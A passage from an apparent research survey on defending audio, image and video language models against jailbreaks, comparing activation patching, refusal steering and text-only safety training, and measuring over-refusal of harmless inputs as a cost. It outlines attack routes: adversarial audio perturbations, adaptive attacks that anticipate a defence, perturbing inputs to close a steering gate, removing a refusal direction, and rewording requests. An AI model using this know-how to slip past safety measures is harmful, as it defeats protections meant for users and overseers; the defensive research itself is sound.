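The rates would probably be lower with a denoised copy, though perhaps not by much. Denoising the whole recording alone blocked 99.2% of attacks, so the denoiser evidently removes most of what makes this attack work. Copying only some of the denoised activations could leave part of the attack in place. The language model version has less margin for this, because it let through more attacks even with perfect replacements.

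Pruning and bias addition avoid most of this problem because they copy nothing from another recording. For these two methods, the encoder has a clear safety advantage. Pruning the top 5% of neurons blocked 99.6% of attacks in the encoder and 60.2% in the language model, with similar chat scores. However, selecting the neurons required comparing clean and attacked recordings, which an operator would have to prepare in advance or approximate.

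### Patching or plain denoising

Denoising alone blocked more attacks than patching the language model did at any setting, and it needs only one run of the model. SPIRIT triples the computation and also has to run the denoiser. The paper doesn't list the three runs, but they are probably one on the incoming recording, one on the denoised copy to find and record the activations, and one with the replacements in place. A voice assistant that has to answer quickly may not have time for the extra computation.

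The argument for patching therefore depends on usability. Patching 5% of the language model gives a chat score half a point higher than denoising does, and lower error rates on both portions of LibriSpeech. But patching 10% gives an error rate of 3.54% on clear speech, slightly worse than the 3.40% with denoising alone. Encoder patching gives better transcription and a slightly higher chat score than denoising, but slightly lower emotion accuracy.

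### Judging answers by their wording

In their word matching, Djanibekov and colleagues counted "Sure", "Here" and "Okay" as signs of compliance, and "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an" as signs of refusal. "As an" is presumably meant to match "As an AI", but it would also match a harmful answer containing "As an example".

One of the four answers the team presents as successful defences of LLaMA-Omni is nonsense that repeats a phrase about legally paying taxes. Counting such answers as safe probably favours the encoder versions, particularly bias addition, because a model that no longer recognises the words is more likely to answer incoherently.

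Word matching can also overstate how often attacks succeed. When asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, the attacked Qwen2-Audio offered a summary of *The Great Gatsby*, which the paper lists among its jailbroken answers. *Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a version of Qwen2-Audio trained to reason about safety. Under one strong attack, 65% of answers began with "Sure", but a moderation model rated only 32.5% of answers harmful. The trained model often agreed at first and then refused.

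The choice of judge can even affect the compliance rate measured before the attack. Djanibekov and colleagues, who used word matching, found that LLaMA-Omni complied with none of their harmful requests. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, used a language model as judge and found that it complied with 41% of theirs. The second study also used a larger set of requests and a different voice, but such a large difference suggests that word matching missed many harmful answers. The two studies nearly agree on Qwen2-Audio, at zero and 0.8%.

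Language model judges make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues compared their judge's labels with one person's on 120 answers to attacked recordings. The judge missed 13 of the 99 answers that the person considered harmful and wrongly flagged two of the other 21. In several cases, SPIRIT's results differ by only a few attacks, so errors at this rate could change their order.

### An attack that didn't account for the defence

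The attacker in these tests had Qwen2-Audio's weights but computed the perturbation against the undefended model. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that resisting such a capable attacker also ensures safety against weaker ones. But they did not test an attacker who knew about the patching and accounted for it when computing the perturbation. Later attackers did this against ALMGuard with some success.

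Chen and colleagues found evidence that an unprepared perturbation can be fragile. They attacked Qwen2-Audio with AdvWave-P, which adds a perturbation to the recording, and succeeded on 76.7% of 520 requests. When they divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed any one of them, the success rate fell to 29% or less. When they removed a random continuous stretch covering half of the bands' width, it fell to 1.5%.

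Recomputing the attack under a comparable restriction restored its success. In a pilot with 20 requests, perturbations confined to a random half of the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average. The comparison is inexact because this half was scattered across the spectrum, while the earlier one was continuous. Still, the result suggests that many kinds of interference stop a ready-made perturbation, but that the attacker can often work around them.

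This may be why denoising, white noise and encoder patching all blocked more than 95% of attacks in the SPIRIT tests. If almost any disturbance is enough to stop an attack, high success rates are weak evidence about which location is best. An attacker who expected SPIRIT could look for a perturbation that survives denoising, so that the replacement activations also carry the attack. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports that some audio perturbations survive standard denoisers.

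Nobody appears to have replicated SPIRIT's comparison. Feng and colleagues describe the method in their survey but tested only an input guard and a safety prompt. The full comparison between locations therefore comes from one model and one attack, and SPIRIT gives only examples for LLaMA-Omni. The comparison did not include semantic attacks, against which patching from a denoised copy should help as little as other ways of cleaning the input.

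### How early a change has to come

The language model in Qwen2-Audio has 32 layers, and a defence may need to act in the first few. Chen and colleagues tested this by restoring attacks instead of blocking them. They removed part of the perturbation from attacked recordings, then replaced the language model's activations for the audio, one layer at a time, with those from the fully attacked recordings. The share of attacks this restored at each layer shows how much influence the audio activations still have at that depth.

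| Where they inserted the attacked activations | Attacks restored |
|---|---|
| Connector output | 83% |
| Layer 8 | 67–75% |
| Layer 12 | 33% |
| Layer 16 | 8% |
| Layers 18 to 30 | 0% |

By the middle layers, the positions that produce the answer have already taken in information from the audio, so changing the audio activations later has little effect. A defence that repaired those activations only in late layers would probably fail for the same reason. Chen and colleagues caution that the experiment can't show where the attack takes effect, and it used only 12 samples. SPIRIT may avoid the late-layer problem by choosing neurons from many layers, but Djanibekov and colleagues do not report how its success varies with depth.

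### Related work on images and robots

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024) is a close parallel for images. It changes activations in both the vision encoder and the language model to stop the model from describing things that aren't in the picture. The method estimates which features are stable by averaging the features of many randomly masked copies of an image. It uses this estimate to derive a direction, which it adds at every layer of the encoder, and it adds a separate direction in the language model. The paper recommends using both because hallucinations can arise in either place, but it doesn't deal with an attacker.

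Changing how a model represents a picture can have quite different effects from changing how it processes the prompt. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example with a photograph of a cat on a couch and a direction meant to turn "cat" into "dog". Applying the direction to the image's vectors made the model describe a dog on a couch with a pillow, while applying it to the text's vectors made the model describe a dog playing in the grass with a cat beside it. This single example is consistent with the idea that errors in perception are best corrected in the vectors that encode what the model perceives.

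Researchers also use activation patching to find where a model goes wrong. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced failures to combine text and images to the middle and later cross-attention layers of models that generate text, and to the final pooling and projection stages of encoders like CLIP. Where to repair a model may therefore depend on its architecture. The patching procedure also depends on the architecture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a separate adapter for each of four model families because images enter their language models in different ways.

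Work on robots suggests a way to reduce the burden on ordinary users. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker places a computed pattern in the camera's view. The team found an internal feature that becomes active when the pattern is present, and subtracted it only when a simple detector applied to the language model's activations reported an attack.

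With the pattern appearing ten times per attempt, this raised the success rate of one robot model, π0.5, from 26.0% to 32.4%, and of another, SmolVLA, from 6.2% to 7.6%. These are small gains. The difference in ordinary use was much larger:

| Task success without an attack | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4% | 41.4% |
| Feature suppressed after detection | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| Feature always suppressed | 35.2% | 19.0% |

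SPIRIT, by contrast, treats every recording as a possible attack. Adding a detector could limit the extra runs and the loss of quality to suspicious recordings, although attackers could then try to fool the detector too. The detector might not need the language model's activations. In Chen and colleagues' speech tests, a classifier that worked on the input recognised perturbed recordings just as well as one that used those activations.

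## Steering the language model toward refusal with directions found in text

Activation steering adds a direction to the language model's activations during use. The operator computes this direction only once, whereas activation patching needs a cleaned copy of every input. To make the model refuse more often, the operator can compute the direction from written prompts, which are much easier to collect than harmful pictures, recordings or videos. Several groups have tested whether such a direction still works when the harmful content is in an image or speech.

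### The refusal direction

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, start with 100 malicious and 100 harmless written instructions. They keep the malicious ones that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers. For each, they record the activation h at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The refusal direction at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

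d = (average h over refused prompts) − (average h over answered prompts)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and leaves what the refused prompts have in common. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector d̂.

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a language model's activations suppresses refusal. D'Incà and colleagues strengthen it instead:

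h′ = h + α · (h · d̂) · d̂

The dot product h · d̂ measures how far the activation already points toward refusal. The update pushes the activation further toward refusal if the dot product is positive, and toward answering if it is negative. α sets the strength of the push.

The language model seems to be the right place to steer a multimodal model toward refusal with directions found in text. Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, found that removing such directions from the language model weakened refusal far more than removing them from the encoder or connector.

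### Why plain steering refuses harmless pictures

D'Incà and colleagues first tried the plain update on three image models. At most layers, the models refused more unsafe pictures than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to some extent. But applying it at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of safe pictures. Raising α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more unsafe pictures, but it also made them refuse more safe ones and reduced their accuracy on ordinary questions.

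The cause is a component that all pictures share. Suppose the activation for a picture is h = m + s, where m is present for any image and s depends on what the image shows. Then:

h · d̂ = m · d̂ + s · d̂

If m · d̂ is large and positive, the total is positive for both safe and unsafe pictures, and the update pushes both toward refusal. D'Incà and colleagues found this pattern in their models, where safe and unsafe pictures pointed toward refusal by almost the same amount.

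Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found a shift in the opposite direction in two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They trained a classifier on the models' activations to separate safe from unsafe written requests. When they applied it to requests with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The direction of the shift may differ between models. In both studies, adding a picture moves the activations in a way that has little to do with harm, so an operator has to correct for that before steering.

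### MARS: subtracting what all images share

MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), the method that D'Incà and colleagues propose, changes the plain update in four ways:

1. Centring. The operator runs 128 randomly coloured images through the model and averages their activations to get μ. These images contain the shared component m but show nothing harmful or harmless. Subtracting the average gives h_c = h − μ.
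2. A one-sided gate. The operator steers only if h_c · d̂ is positive, and otherwise leaves the activation alone.
3. A limit on step size. Let r be the distance from h_c to the nearer of the two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts. The steered activation is h + r · d̂. The limit is meant to keep the activation within a region that the text prompts cover.
4. Layer choice. The operator scores each layer using written prompts alone. A layer scores well if a second set of prompts gives nearly the same direction, if the two averages correctly sort new prompts, and if harmless prompts lie well on the answering side.

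MARS steers only while the model produces the first token of its answer, because the opening largely settles whether the rest is a refusal.

A two-coordinate example shows how the steps work together. Let the first coordinate measure refusal, so that d̂ = (1, 0), and let μ = (3, 1). After centring, the text averages are (4, 0) for refused prompts and (−4, 0) for answered ones. The plain update uses α = 1.

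| Picture | Original h | After plain steering | Centred h_c | After MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | (2.5, 5) | (5, 5) | (−0.5, 4) | (2.5, 5) |
| Violent scene | (4, 5) | (8, 5) | (1, 4) | (9, 5) |
| Kitchen knife | (3.1, 5) | (6.2, 5) | (0.1, 4) | (8.7, 5) |

Plain steering pushes all three pictures toward refusal. With MARS, the beach picture's first coordinate is negative after centring, so the gate stays closed. The violent scene is √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the average for refused prompts, and MARS moves it by 5.

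The knife's centred activation barely points toward refusal, yet it moves by 5.6, slightly more than the violent scene's. Once the gate opens, the step always has length r, however weak the sign of harm. This weakness may explain some of the remaining over-refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues asked five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to caption pictures from ViSU, a collection of paired safe and unsafe images made for Safe-CLIP. They also tested SASA, which trains a classifier on the model's activations and substitutes a fixed refusal when it detects a problem. Unlike MARS, SASA needs harmful multimodal examples for training. The table shows the percentage of pictures the models refused to caption.

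| Model | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, SASA | Safe, no defence | Safe, MARS | Safe, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 90.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 71.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 60.2 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 65.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 13.7 |

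MARS works best on Qwen3-VL, which then refuses more than five times as many unsafe pictures as before and about one safe picture in 45. With MARS, InternVL 3.5 refuses about one safe picture in ten, which would annoy many users. SASA's results vary more. With SASA, Gemma 3 refuses most unsafe pictures but also most safe ones.

These rates come from matching stock phrases, so they don't show why a model refused. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues point out in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) that models also refuse when a picture lacks the information needed to answer. They built a direction from these refusals. Steering along it had small effects and didn't cause blanket refusal, so steering doesn't always cause over-refusal.

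Centring matters most for safe pictures. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of them and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%. Centring was more of a trade-off on Qwen3-VL, where it cut refusal of safe pictures from 14.8% to 2.2% but also cut refusal of unsafe ones from 97.9% to 78.5%. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

Removing the gate hardly changed refusals but lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, by up to about two points. Steering every layer instead of the chosen one reduced refusal of unsafe pictures to below 1% on Gemma 3 and Molmo2, and halved InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

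With the full method, four of the five models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a related set of university-level questions, to within 0.1 points. Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a loss of a quarter of its correct answers, though D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of safe ViSU pictures, so a test on ordinary photographs can miss serious harm to other uses. Neither centring nor the gate seems to be the cause of the drop, since removing either one changed Qwen3.5's score on MMMU-Pro by less than two points. SASA lowered Qwen3.5's MMMU accuracy even more, to 30.8%.

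### MARS on harmful pictures and videos

HADES pairs harmful pictures with written requests. Molmo2 refused 89.4% of the time when the request was openly harmful, but only 17.2% of the time when D'Incà and colleagues kept the same picture and asked neutrally how to perform the activity shown. How often Molmo2 refused therefore depended heavily on the typed words. MARS raised refusal of the neutral version to more than 90% on Molmo2, and from 17.9% to 59.2% on Gemma 3.

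On videos, MARS uses the same text direction and the same coloured still images. D'Incà and colleagues tested it on 2,264 unsafe videos paired with innocent-sounding prompts:

| Model | Refused, no defence (%) | Refused, MARS (%) | Refused, SASA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8 | 69.2 | 88.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8 | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 88.6 |

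The text direction evidently carries over well from still images to video in three of the models, but not in InternVL 3.5. D'Incà and colleagues note that InternVL 3.5's refusal rate rose about 2.5 times, much as in the other models, but the model still answered nearly nine requests in ten. SASA's much higher refusal rate suggests that the model's activations contain a usable sign of harm and that the text direction misses most of it. D'Incà and colleagues don't report how often MARS refuses harmless videos.

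MARS also depends on how well the model refuses harmful requests in text. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, which left few examples for computing the direction. Steering still raised its refusal rate from close to zero by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 on unsafe ViSU pictures, but the model continued to answer most of the harmful requests.

### SARSteer: a refusal written next to the recording

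In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tried steering with two directions computed from speech. The first led from harmful to harmless spoken questions, and the second from harmful questions that the model answered to those it refused. On Qwen2-Audio, the first direction raised the attack success rate for 250 harmful spoken questions from 51.6% to 84.0%, and the second raised it to 90.8%.

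The 84.0% is not very surprising, because moving a harmful question's activation toward a harmless one's could be expected to make the model more willing to answer. The failure of the answered-to-refused direction is more informative, because that direction should have promoted refusal. Lin and colleagues attribute both failures to how the model represents speech. Written harmful and harmless questions overlap in the early layers and separate in the middle layers, but spoken ones form separate groups from the start. This early split may reflect sound or wording more than harm. If so, a direction computed from it would have little to do with refusal.

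SARSteer therefore leaves the recording alone and changes the text prompt p that accompanies it. Lin and colleagues add the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the prompt and measure the effect on the activations, averaged over 100 harmful recordings a:

v = average of [ h(a, p + refusal sentence) − h(a, p) ]

Because the same recording appears in both terms, most of its own contribution cancels.

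To protect harmless questions, they then collect activations for 100 harmless recordings and use principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which these vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the final vector is:

v⊥ = v − U·Uᵀ·v

If v were (3, 4) and harmless recordings varied only along the second coordinate, v⊥ would be (3, 0). SARSteer adds 0.1·v⊥ to the activations at every layer for every generated token.

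SARSteer has no gate, so it applies the same steering to harmless questions as to harmful ones. Lin and colleagues argue that the steering has little effect on harmless questions because the model's tendency to refuse them depends mainly on the directions they removed. Their tests give this some support. Without the removal step, the defence blocked about as many attacks but struck a worse balance between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones.

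SARSteer reduced attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 10.8%. The reductions were smaller on newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral-Mini. With SARSteer, these two models and Qwen3-Omni refused at most 1.6% of harmless questions. This was a demanding test because each harmless question closely resembled a harmful one, such as how to obtain an official bank statement rather than how to make a fake one. On Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, graded answer quality on ordinary speech, music and other sounds changed by only 0.1 points out of 10.

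### SafeSteer: correcting the first words of an answer

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's choice of words as well as its activations. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens and computes the activation that would follow each one. It then scores these activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the first few steps of an answer, tokens that begin a refusal score differently from those that begin a harmful reply, and SafeSteer uses this score to favour the safer candidates. It chooses only among likely tokens, which keeps the text fluent, but if none of them starts a refusal, the answer can only become safer gradually. Correcting more than the first few steps added little protection.

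SafeSteer also uses a direction that links text and images. Zeng and colleagues find this direction by comparing the average activation for harmful requests written as text with the average for harmful requests shown as pictures. When the probe classifies an input as harmful, they shift its activation to make the harm as clear as it would be in text.

The table compares attack success on FigStep with two measures of ordinary use. The arrows show the change from no defence to SafeSteer.

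| Model | FigStep success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MM-Vet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.8 → 23.4 | 15.8 → 14.0 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 → 1.8 | 21.3 → 15.4 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.6 → 0.6 | 22.2 → 11.3 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

All three models refused harmless requests less often with the defence, which is unusual for one that promotes refusal. Accuracy on MM-Vet fell on two of the three models, even though Zeng and colleagues apparently trained the probe on 200 harmless examples from that benchmark. MM-Vet has only a few more questions than that, so it is not an independent test.

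The probe takes about two minutes to train. Qwen2.5-VL produced 93 tokens per second with SafeSteer and 98 without it, while the image-to-text method ECSO reduced the speed to 29.

### When the picture makes a harmless question harmful

Some harmful requests contain no harmful words. A user might attach a photograph of a pistol and ask for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item". In a pilot test for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Xiao, Cui and colleagues found that a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but to 53.3% when it was in the image.

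They also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL. In 37% of them, the model appeared to overlook the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without treating it as a reason for caution, so better perception alone would not have prevented most of these failures. In the pistol example, the model correctly named the weapon and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

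Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), starts from a difference of means between two kinds of harmful input:

v₀ = (average h over harmful text that the model refuses) − (average h over risky image-text pairs that it answers)

Xiao and colleagues compute this direction at many layers and choose the one that most increases the model's tendency to refuse risky pairs compared with ordinary questions. In Qwen3-VL, this selectivity was clear at layer 16, just before the layers where steering most easily makes the model refuse anything. They therefore interpret the direction as an early warning of risk rather than a direct command to refuse.

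They then train the direction, keeping the model's weights fixed, to minimise:

L = λ₁·[E_risky(v₀) − E_risky(v)]₊ + λ₂·E_benign(v) + λ₃·[R_risky(v₀) − R_risky(v)]₊ + λ₄·K_benign(v)

E is how far the direction moves activations in a later layer, R is the tendency to refuse, and K is the change in the probabilities of the next token. The brackets [ ]₊ set negative values to zero, and the λs set the weight of each term. The terms penalise any weakening of the original direction's effect on risky inputs and any effect at all on benign ones. SRT is meant to train the direction itself to be selective, whereas MARS uses a gate. Training takes about 30 minutes on four A100 processors but requires multimodal examples, which MARS does not need.

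SIUO pairs questions and pictures that are harmless separately but unsafe together. VLSBench pairs harmless text with unsafe pictures. The table again compares no defence with SRT, showing the percentage of unsafe responses on these two sets and the attack success rate on FigStep.

| Model | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 46.7 → 19.8 | 34.1 → 1.5 | 28.6 → 8.2 |
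| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 68.9 → 23.4 | 69.4 → 3.0 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 70.1 → 31.1 | 89.2 → 11.7 | 42.8 → 1.4 |

Xiao and colleagues took 300 training examples from VLSBench, which might have made that result look better. But when they trained on SIUO instead, attacks on Qwen3-VL still succeeded only 3.2% of the time on VLSBench. SRT also worked on models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, larger than those in most of this research. It did much worse on another set of harmless questions with unsafe pictures, from HoliSafe, where attacks on Qwen3-VL still succeeded 64.5% of the time. That test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the figure may include answers that gave a suitable warning.

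The share of Qwen3-VL's answers on SIUO that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more. Scores on general tests changed little, though one of them, MM-Vet, also supplied the harmless training examples. On MME, a separate test of perception and reasoning, Qwen3-VL's score went from 2,390 to 2,389. Xiao and colleagues did not test harmless questions about dangerous-looking pictures, such as a chef's question about a knife.

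They also tested ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' method, which removes the part of the image-induced shift that affects safety. On HoliSafe's pairs of harmless text and harmless images, it raised attack success on Qwen3-VL from 56.7% to 86.5%. If images push Qwen3-VL toward refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues found, removing the shift would make refusal less likely, which may explain the result. A correction that suits LLaVA-1.5 may therefore weaken a newer model's safety.

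### Perturbations and reworded requests

The tests of MARS, SafeSteer and SRT used only semantic attacks. They don't show whether steering would stop an attacker who computes a perturbation.

Lin and colleagues ran PGD against SARSteer, changing each audio sample by at most 0.005. Attack success on Qwen2-Audio was 24.4% without the defence and 6.0% with it. But the same questions succeeded 51.6% of the time without any perturbation, so this version of PGD weakened the attack. Random noise had about the same effect, with 27.2% success without steering and 7.2% with it. SARSteer therefore still works on slightly degraded speech, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform against an effective perturbation attack.

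*Steering Away from Harm* (2024) describes a defence against computed image perturbations. The defence derives its steering directions from perturbed images instead of text, and it already included a form of centring. It also adjusts the steering strength for each input, because a fixed strength badly damaged performance on harmless inputs. In the paper's tests, the perturbed images used to build each direction had the same perturbation budget as the attack, but an operator would not normally know that budget in advance.

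An attacker with the model's weights could target MARS's gate. In the two-coordinate example, the violent scene has a centred refusal coordinate of 1. A perturbation that lowers it by slightly more than 1 closes the gate, and MARS then does nothing. PGD is well suited to finding such a perturbation, particularly with an ordinary encoder. SARSteer and SRT have no gate, but an attacker could include their fixed directions in the gradient calculation.

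Attackers may be able to weaken steering defences without access to the model's weights. *SteerProbe* (2026) reports that reformulating requests in text, images or both, while keeping their intent, more than doubled the average rate of harmful answers under three such defences.

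## Safety training on text alone: what carries over to images, video and sound

Unlike steering, safety training changes the language model's weights. Developers can train the model on written harmful requests and safe answers, in the hope that it will also refuse when the harmful content is in a picture or recording. If it does, they do not need to build a new collection of harmful examples, each with a matching question and answer, for every type of input.

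### Why safety might carry over, and why it might not

Every input reaches the language model as vectors in one sequence, which the same layers process. If the connector turns a photograph of a gun into vectors that work much like the word "gun", a model that refuses written requests about guns should also refuse when the photograph supplies that word. Developers train for this kind of match. According to *The Alignment Curse* (2026), developers of models such as Qwen2.5-Omni typically begin by holding the language model fixed and adjusting the audio encoder and connector until sounds map into the same space as words. The paper also links this match to the risk that attacks written for text carry over to speech.

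The objection is that inputs matched to text closely enough for captioning may not be matched closely enough for refusal. Training rewards correct answers, and a model can answer correctly from vectors that are far from those of any text. Safety training on text may never have affected how the model responds to such vectors.

A simplified model shows what is at stake. Suppose the language model refuses whenever a score s(h) = w·h + b is positive, where h is its activation at some layer. Let h_text come from a written description and h_image from the picture itself. Then:

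s(h_image) = s(h_text) + w·(h_image − h_text)

If the description scores 2, the model still refuses when switching to the picture lowers the score by 1.5, but answers when the switch lowers it by 3. Text training can raise the description's score without moving the picture any closer to its description, so it may protect against some pictures even when the match is poor.

### Textual unlearning

An early result in favour of transfer came from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They trained only the language model of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using text. For a harmful question q with a harmful answer a and a standard refusal r, they minimised:

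L = −0.5·ℓ(q, a) + ℓ(q, r) + D

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. D measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from the original model's.

The experiments used six datasets. Harmful written questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary written questions from TruthfulQA, and ordinary questions about images from VQAv2. The image attacks came from FigStep, JailBreakV and Jailbreak in Pieces, which puts harmful objects such as drug equipment in the picture. For comparison, the team also trained models on images with text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, as classified by the guard model Llama Guard.

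| Training | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Refusal examples, FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusal examples, JailBreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning kept attack success below 8% on both models, and accuracy on VQAv2 barely changed. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with multimodal data brings no added benefit and can take six times as much computation.

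Unlearning on text clearly saves time, but the text and image datasets compared differ in variety. FigStep is small and contains only questions written in images, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF covers many kinds of harm. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained on the more varied JailBreakV images, the result on Jailbreak in Pieces was almost the same as with text. They attribute the weaker results of image-based unlearning to narrow coverage. Their experiment is better evidence for using varied data than for leaving out images.

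Unlearning can also damage the model. The negative logarithm of a probability has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering L by making harmful answers less likely, even if the model gets worse at everything else. The protective term D covers only written questions. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5. The model responded safely at least 95% of the time on three image benchmarks, but its scores on MME and MM-Vet fell to zero because its answers became repetitive. Training the model on written examples of refusal gave similar safety without this collapse. Chakraborty and colleagues found no such damage on VQAv2, so the outcome may depend on the training settings.

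### The same harm as a caption and as a picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported a much less encouraging result in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and generated a caption for each. They then gave a model either the picture or the caption and asked it to describe the toxic content. The table shows the percentage defence success rate, averaged over the seven categories.

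| Multimodal model | Its language model alone, captions | Full model, captions | Full model, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

Learning to process images left safety on text almost intact, but hardly any of that safety carried over to images. Qwen-VL-Chat's defence success rate for alcohol was 83% with captions and 5% with pictures. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because describing a photograph of a beer bottle is harmless, so some of the difference may come from needless refusals of text.

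To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues instructed the models to apologise if the input was toxic. They then used the model's output layer to convert the activation at each layer j into word probabilities Pⱼ, and measured how much each word gained over the previous layer:

Dⱼ(word) = log [ Pⱼ(word) / Pⱼ₋₁(word) ]

They defined the start of refusal as the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word. For toxic captions, refusal began within a limited band of layers, where the model's attention to the toxic words also peaked. Blocking attention to those words in this band weakened refusal more than blocking it elsewhere.

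In the same layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were much less similar than CLIP's own features for the pair. Adding the caption's average activation to the picture's activations restored some refusals, particularly in these layers. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that poor alignment causes the failure. But the added activations also bring in the harmful description, which could trigger a refusal even if the model represents the picture no better than before.

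Their remedy, text-guided alignment (TGA), changes how developers teach the model to process images. Each training image comes with a generated caption and a related text retrieved from a collection of about 1.16 million. Let Iⱼ, Cⱼ and Rⱼ be the average activations at layer j for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. TGA adds this loss to the usual one for correct answers:

L_guide = Σⱼ { −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log[ 1 + exp( cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) ) ] }

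The first part pulls the image's activations toward those of its caption. The second adds a penalty that grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. Training uses LLaVA's usual images and includes no examples of refusing harmful pictures.

TGA raised the average defence success rate on pictures to 21.2%, nearly two-thirds of the rate the underlying language model achieved on captions. Scores on POPE and SEED-Bench, a general test of image and video understanding, stayed within 0.3 points of a comparable LLaVA-1.5. Better alignment seems to help, although it can pass on only the safety the language model already has. TGA also requires training on about 1.2 million images, for which the team used 64 processors. It therefore suits developers building a new model better than those repairing an existing one.

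Xu and colleagues also report that TGA did better than textual unlearning, which averaged 13.5%. However, they name the version that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images, so the comparison does not appear to test text-only unlearning.

### Where the harm lies

In the tests that favour text training, the typed words often reveal the harm. Hu and colleagues checked four image benchmarks, including JailBreakV, by using a guard model to classify each request with and without its picture. The guard model classified fewer than 1% of requests as harmful only when the picture was included. A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark by using only the text.

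VLSBench removes this shortcut. Its 2,241 pairs combine a picture with a question that GPT-4o rewrote to remove any hint of harm. In one pair, the question is how to get fast results with "this equipment", and the picture shows drugs and syringes. Hu and colleagues compared training on written refusals with training on VLGuard's pictures and safe answers. The table shows the percentage of responses that refused or gave a suitable warning.

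| Model | No safety training | Text only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

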